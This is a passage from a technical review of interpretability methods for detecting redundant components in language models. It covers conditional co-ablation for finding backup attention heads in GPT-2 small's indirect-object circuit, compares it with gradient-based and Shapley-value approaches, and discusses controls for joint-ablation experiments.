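Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times the damage predicted by adding up the single losses, while the effects of random sets of the same size roughly added up. Within each group, the name movers and the backup heads, the joint loss was no larger than the sum of the single losses, so removing either group alone would have shown no sign of redundancy. The two groups compensate for each other, and the joint loss exceeds the sum only when members of both are removed. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the intact model's logit difference of 2.57 remained, so the model had other ways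 of favouring the right name.

### The number of sets to test

In all of these studies, researchers used some clue to choose which units to remove together, because testing every set is impossible. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds to ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on 48 prompts, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that speed, testing all 10,296 pairs would take three and a half minutes, and testing all 487,344 triples would take less than three hours. But there are about $9 \times 10^{15}$ sets of eleven heads, and testing them all would take six million years.

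Testing every combination becomes impractical at smaller group sizes in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and runs more slowly, so testing every pair of heads would take about a day and every triple about a year. Its MLP layers contain more than 450,000 neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs.

A search that adds one unit at a time to the set being removed needs far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it has no basis for choosing the first unit if no single removal has an effect.

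### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of the search by starting from a *primary set* of heads that researchers already know to be important, such as the three name movers. Conditional co-ablation then ranks the other heads in five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each head outside the primary set in turn, and measure how much the logits change.
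3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits again, as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn, and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract each head's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

In symbols, let $z_M$ be the logits after removing a set of heads $M$. The growth in the effect of head $u$ when the primary set $S$ is missing is

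$$G_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

The size of a change $v$ in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over the prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift that raises or lowers all the logits equally, because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to any prompt.

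In an OR gate with A as the primary set, removing B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 once A is removed, so B's growth is 1. An irrelevant head has a growth of 0, and so does an important head whose effect is the same with or without A. The method takes two ablations per head, so its compute scales linearly with the number of heads. It took 5.7 seconds on GPT-2 small and 6 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B.

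Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about the method. The first states that measurements of individual heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Their example has an output of

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and $b$ is the activation of the backup. A third unit, $n$, is also active but doesn't affect the output. While $q$ is 1, removing $b$ changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. The same is true of $n$. If both have an activation of 1, then their activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects are identical, and any score calculated from these three numbers must rate them equally. But when $q$ is 0, removing $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing $n$ still does nothing.

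This proves that such cases can exist, but not that they are common. The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute a little in the intact model, so they are not perfectly dormant. The proposition also doesn't cover other information about the intact model, such as weights, attention patterns or correlations between heads.

The second proposition links the method to the interaction terms from the algebra of joint removal. If $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ is the change from removing it after $S$, then

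$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

This is because the joint effect of removing $S$ and $u$ is the sum of all single effects and interactions among them. Subtracting the effect of removing $S$ cancels every term that doesn't contain $u$. Subtracting the single effect of $u$ then leaves only its interactions with one or more members of $S$. With three name movers in $S$, there are seven such interactions, and the method measures only their sum.

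Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in that sum. The ranking also compares only the sizes of the two effects, not their directions, so a head that switches from lowering the right answer to raising it by the same amount could have a growth of 0 despite a large interaction.

### Recovering the known backup heads

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is what random guessing would score. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. Ranking heads only by their effect once the name movers were removed scored 0.758, because it also places heads that were already important before the removal near the top.

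The AUC overstates how useful the ranking is as a short list. The top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top twenty included six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight backups in the top twenty and raised the AUC to 0.984. But Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction because dividing by a very small intact effect is unstable.

The test also favours any method that removes the name movers, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by removing them. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads. They chose five heads that attend to the right name, have weights suited to copying it, and contribute little in the intact model. Three of these were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444.

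All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, so a ranking could do well just by favouring late heads. Conditional co-ablation still scored 0.909 when only heads in those layers were compared. Holding the normalization scale at its original values raised the score on all heads to 0.983, so rescaling can't explain the result either.

In the most demanding control, Gong and colleagues removed other heads instead of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage caused by removing them, the size of the resulting change in the logits, and their depth in the network. On new prompts, these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40. The backup heads therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any disturbance of that size.

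However, researchers can find the backups nearly as well using information from the intact model. Ranking heads by *co-activation*, or how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, scored 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the right name scored 0.96, although a researcher would have to know in advance to look for this pattern. Neither result contradicts the first proposition, which covers only activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects measured one head at a time.

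### Testing the selected heads

A high rank shows that a head matters more after the primary set is removed, but not that the head's own output changed. To test whether it did, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and fixed the outputs of the eight highest-ranked heads at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by another 0.90. Fixing the outputs would have had no effect if they had not changed after the ablation, so their change was part of the repair.

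Gong and colleagues also added the eight selected heads to a circuit that lacked backups. Wang and colleagues had compared a circuit with the full model after many different removals, but Gong and colleagues removed only the name movers. They defined incompleteness as the gap between the circuit's loss and the full model's loss after that removal. Adding the eight heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24. The table compares these results with those from other ways of choosing eight heads. Its last column gives the KL divergence on unrelated text after removing the name movers and the selected heads.

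| How the heads were chosen | Documented backups | Extra loss when held fixed | Incompleteness | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| At random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Neither test is enough alone. Ranking heads by their effect after removal completes the circuit best, but the heads it selects include only one documented backup and contribute almost nothing to the repair. Heads chosen by co-activation cause the largest extra loss when held fixed, but they complete the circuit poorly. Holding a suppressing head fixed also causes a loss, because the head can no longer reduce its suppression, so this test can't distinguish backups from released suppression.

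Conditional co-ablation does reasonably well in every column, but its eight heads are not equivalent to the documented backups. Removing them along with the name movers gave logit differences that were, on average, 0.99 away from those after removing the documented backups, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Gong and colleagues used four primary sets from GPT-2 small, each with three kinds of prompt, and measured repair by holding one other head fixed at a time. The average rank correlation between this repair and the growth score was only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so the score is related to repair, but too weakly to predict which heads do the repairing. The correlation may be low partly because the other heads can still compensate when only one is held fixed.

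They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of tokens. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, together with ten heads chosen by the method. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the same four with ten random heads. But in three of the eight models, choosing the ten heads by single ablation led to even more damage. Greater damage is also weak evidence that a method has found substitutes, because removing heads that are important on their own does damage too.

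### Methods that don't need a primary set

Noising and denoising can reveal redundancy without a list of important heads. Gong and colleagues note that standard circuit searches can leave out redundant paths, and that Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in 2025 to recover them. Chen's group describes circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate outputs the sum of its inputs, so removing an input from a full set changes the output by the same amount as adding it to an empty one. In AND and OR gates the two changes differ, so two tests per unit are enough to tell the three gates apart.

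The two tests together take about as many runs as conditional co-ablation but give less specific information. A unit that looks like an input to an OR gate has a substitute somewhere, and the tests don't show where. They also miss the inputs of a majority vote.

Researchers have also corrected the gradient methods that approximate ablation. One of these, AtP, multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the score to estimate the effect of every head from one forward and one backward pass. Compensation can make the estimate too small. In the earlier toy model, unit A adds 2.0 to the output, and unit B cancels 70% of it. A's gradient is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so the estimate is $0.3 \times 2.0 = 0.6$, although A's direct effect is 2.0.

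A later version, AtP* with GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's components. Blocking B's layer restores A's gradient to 1 and the estimate to 2.0. GIM (Edin et al., 2025) also changes the backward pass to account for interactions.

GradDrop can recover a unit whose importance was hidden by compensation, but it doesn't reveal a dormant backup. In the example $q + (1-q)b$, the gradient for $b$ is zero because the primary signal is present, and blocking other gradients doesn't remove that signal. The results on the IOI task fit this explanation. AtP* with GradDrop scored an AUC of 0.665, and its top eight heads included no documented backups. When Gong and colleagues calculated these scores before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the AUC rose to 0.938. Most of the benefit of conditional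 co-ablation therefore comes from comparing the two conditions, and a gradient estimate can replace the ablations with little loss of accuracy.

In Ye's sorting models, some components had large gradients but did little damage when removed one at a time. Removing them together did great damage, so their gradients were a better guide to the group's importance than the single ablations were. Ye, however, argues that gradients overvalue these components.

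Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the Shapley value to parts of a network, averaging each unit's effect over random orders of removal. In some orders, a unit's substitutes are removed before it, so a redundant unit gets credit even if no one has identified its substitutes. This is practical for the heads of a small model such as GPT-2 small, where 100 random orders would take 14,400 ablations, or about five minutes at the speed above. A single order of all the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 450,000 ablations.

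The larger problem is that the average is hard to interpret. In a random order, a head is as likely to be removed late as early, so about half of the measurements for that head come from a model that has already lost more than half of its heads. Such a model may work very differently from the intact one.

### Objections to joint ablation and their controls

A large joint loss can have causes other than redundancy, and different controls rule out different ones:

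| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| Removing that many units would always do this much damage | Remove random sets of the same size, or other sets that are important |
| The removal damages the model in general | Test on unrelated text, or on a question that doesn't need the units |
| The researchers picked the set because it did damage | Test on new data, and repeat the search with shuffled groups |
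| The scale exaggerates joint effects | Compare joint and summed losses on the logit difference, and do the same for random sets |
| Any disturbance would make the other heads matter more | Start from the wrong primary set, matched for damage |
| The other heads didn't change their output | Hold them at their outputs from the intact model |

Random sets are the most common control, but a weak one, because most heads or neurons contribute little to any given task. Removing a random set may therefore do little damage even if removing any group of important units would do a lot. In the eight-model test, Gong and colleagues also compared their ten heads with each model's next ten strongest induction heads. Conditional co-ablation did more damage in five of the eight models, a much narrower advantage than it had over random sets.

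Searching through thousands of groups will turn up some that pass any test by chance. Shilov and colleagues estimated how many by shuffling neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller version of their search, the real groups passed all the causal tests on 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled groups on 2.91%. A group that passes on only a few prompts may therefore have passed by chance, unlike the "an" group, which passed on more than 20,000 prompts.

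Lietzow and colleagues chose which heads to ablate and measured the effect of ablating them on the same images. They then repeated the procedure on pictures of other odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand. In Qwen-VL 7B, 19 of the original 21 heads were selected again. Ablating the newly selected group flipped 48.5% of the answers that relied on general knowledge and 6.1% of those that relied on the picture. The original selection is therefore unlikely to have depended on the particular images used, although the new test had only 33 images.

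Even with controls, the result depends on which units the researcher removes. Removing a larger set can do less damage, as with the IOI circuit. Ablating the six "an" neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, but ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in the six layers that contain them, including the original six neurons, gave only 3.15.

Conditional co-ablation also depends on its primary set. An incomplete set can still work, since starting from a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that finding the primary set is a separate problem. Single ablation may miss the name movers because the backups compensate for them, but Wang and colleagues found them by their direct effects.

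Even a well-controlled joint loss doesn't show how much of the loss to attribute to each group. Researchers can instead break down the 1.30 lost by removing all eleven heads into the losses from removing each group alone (0.28 and 0.30) and the interaction (0.72).
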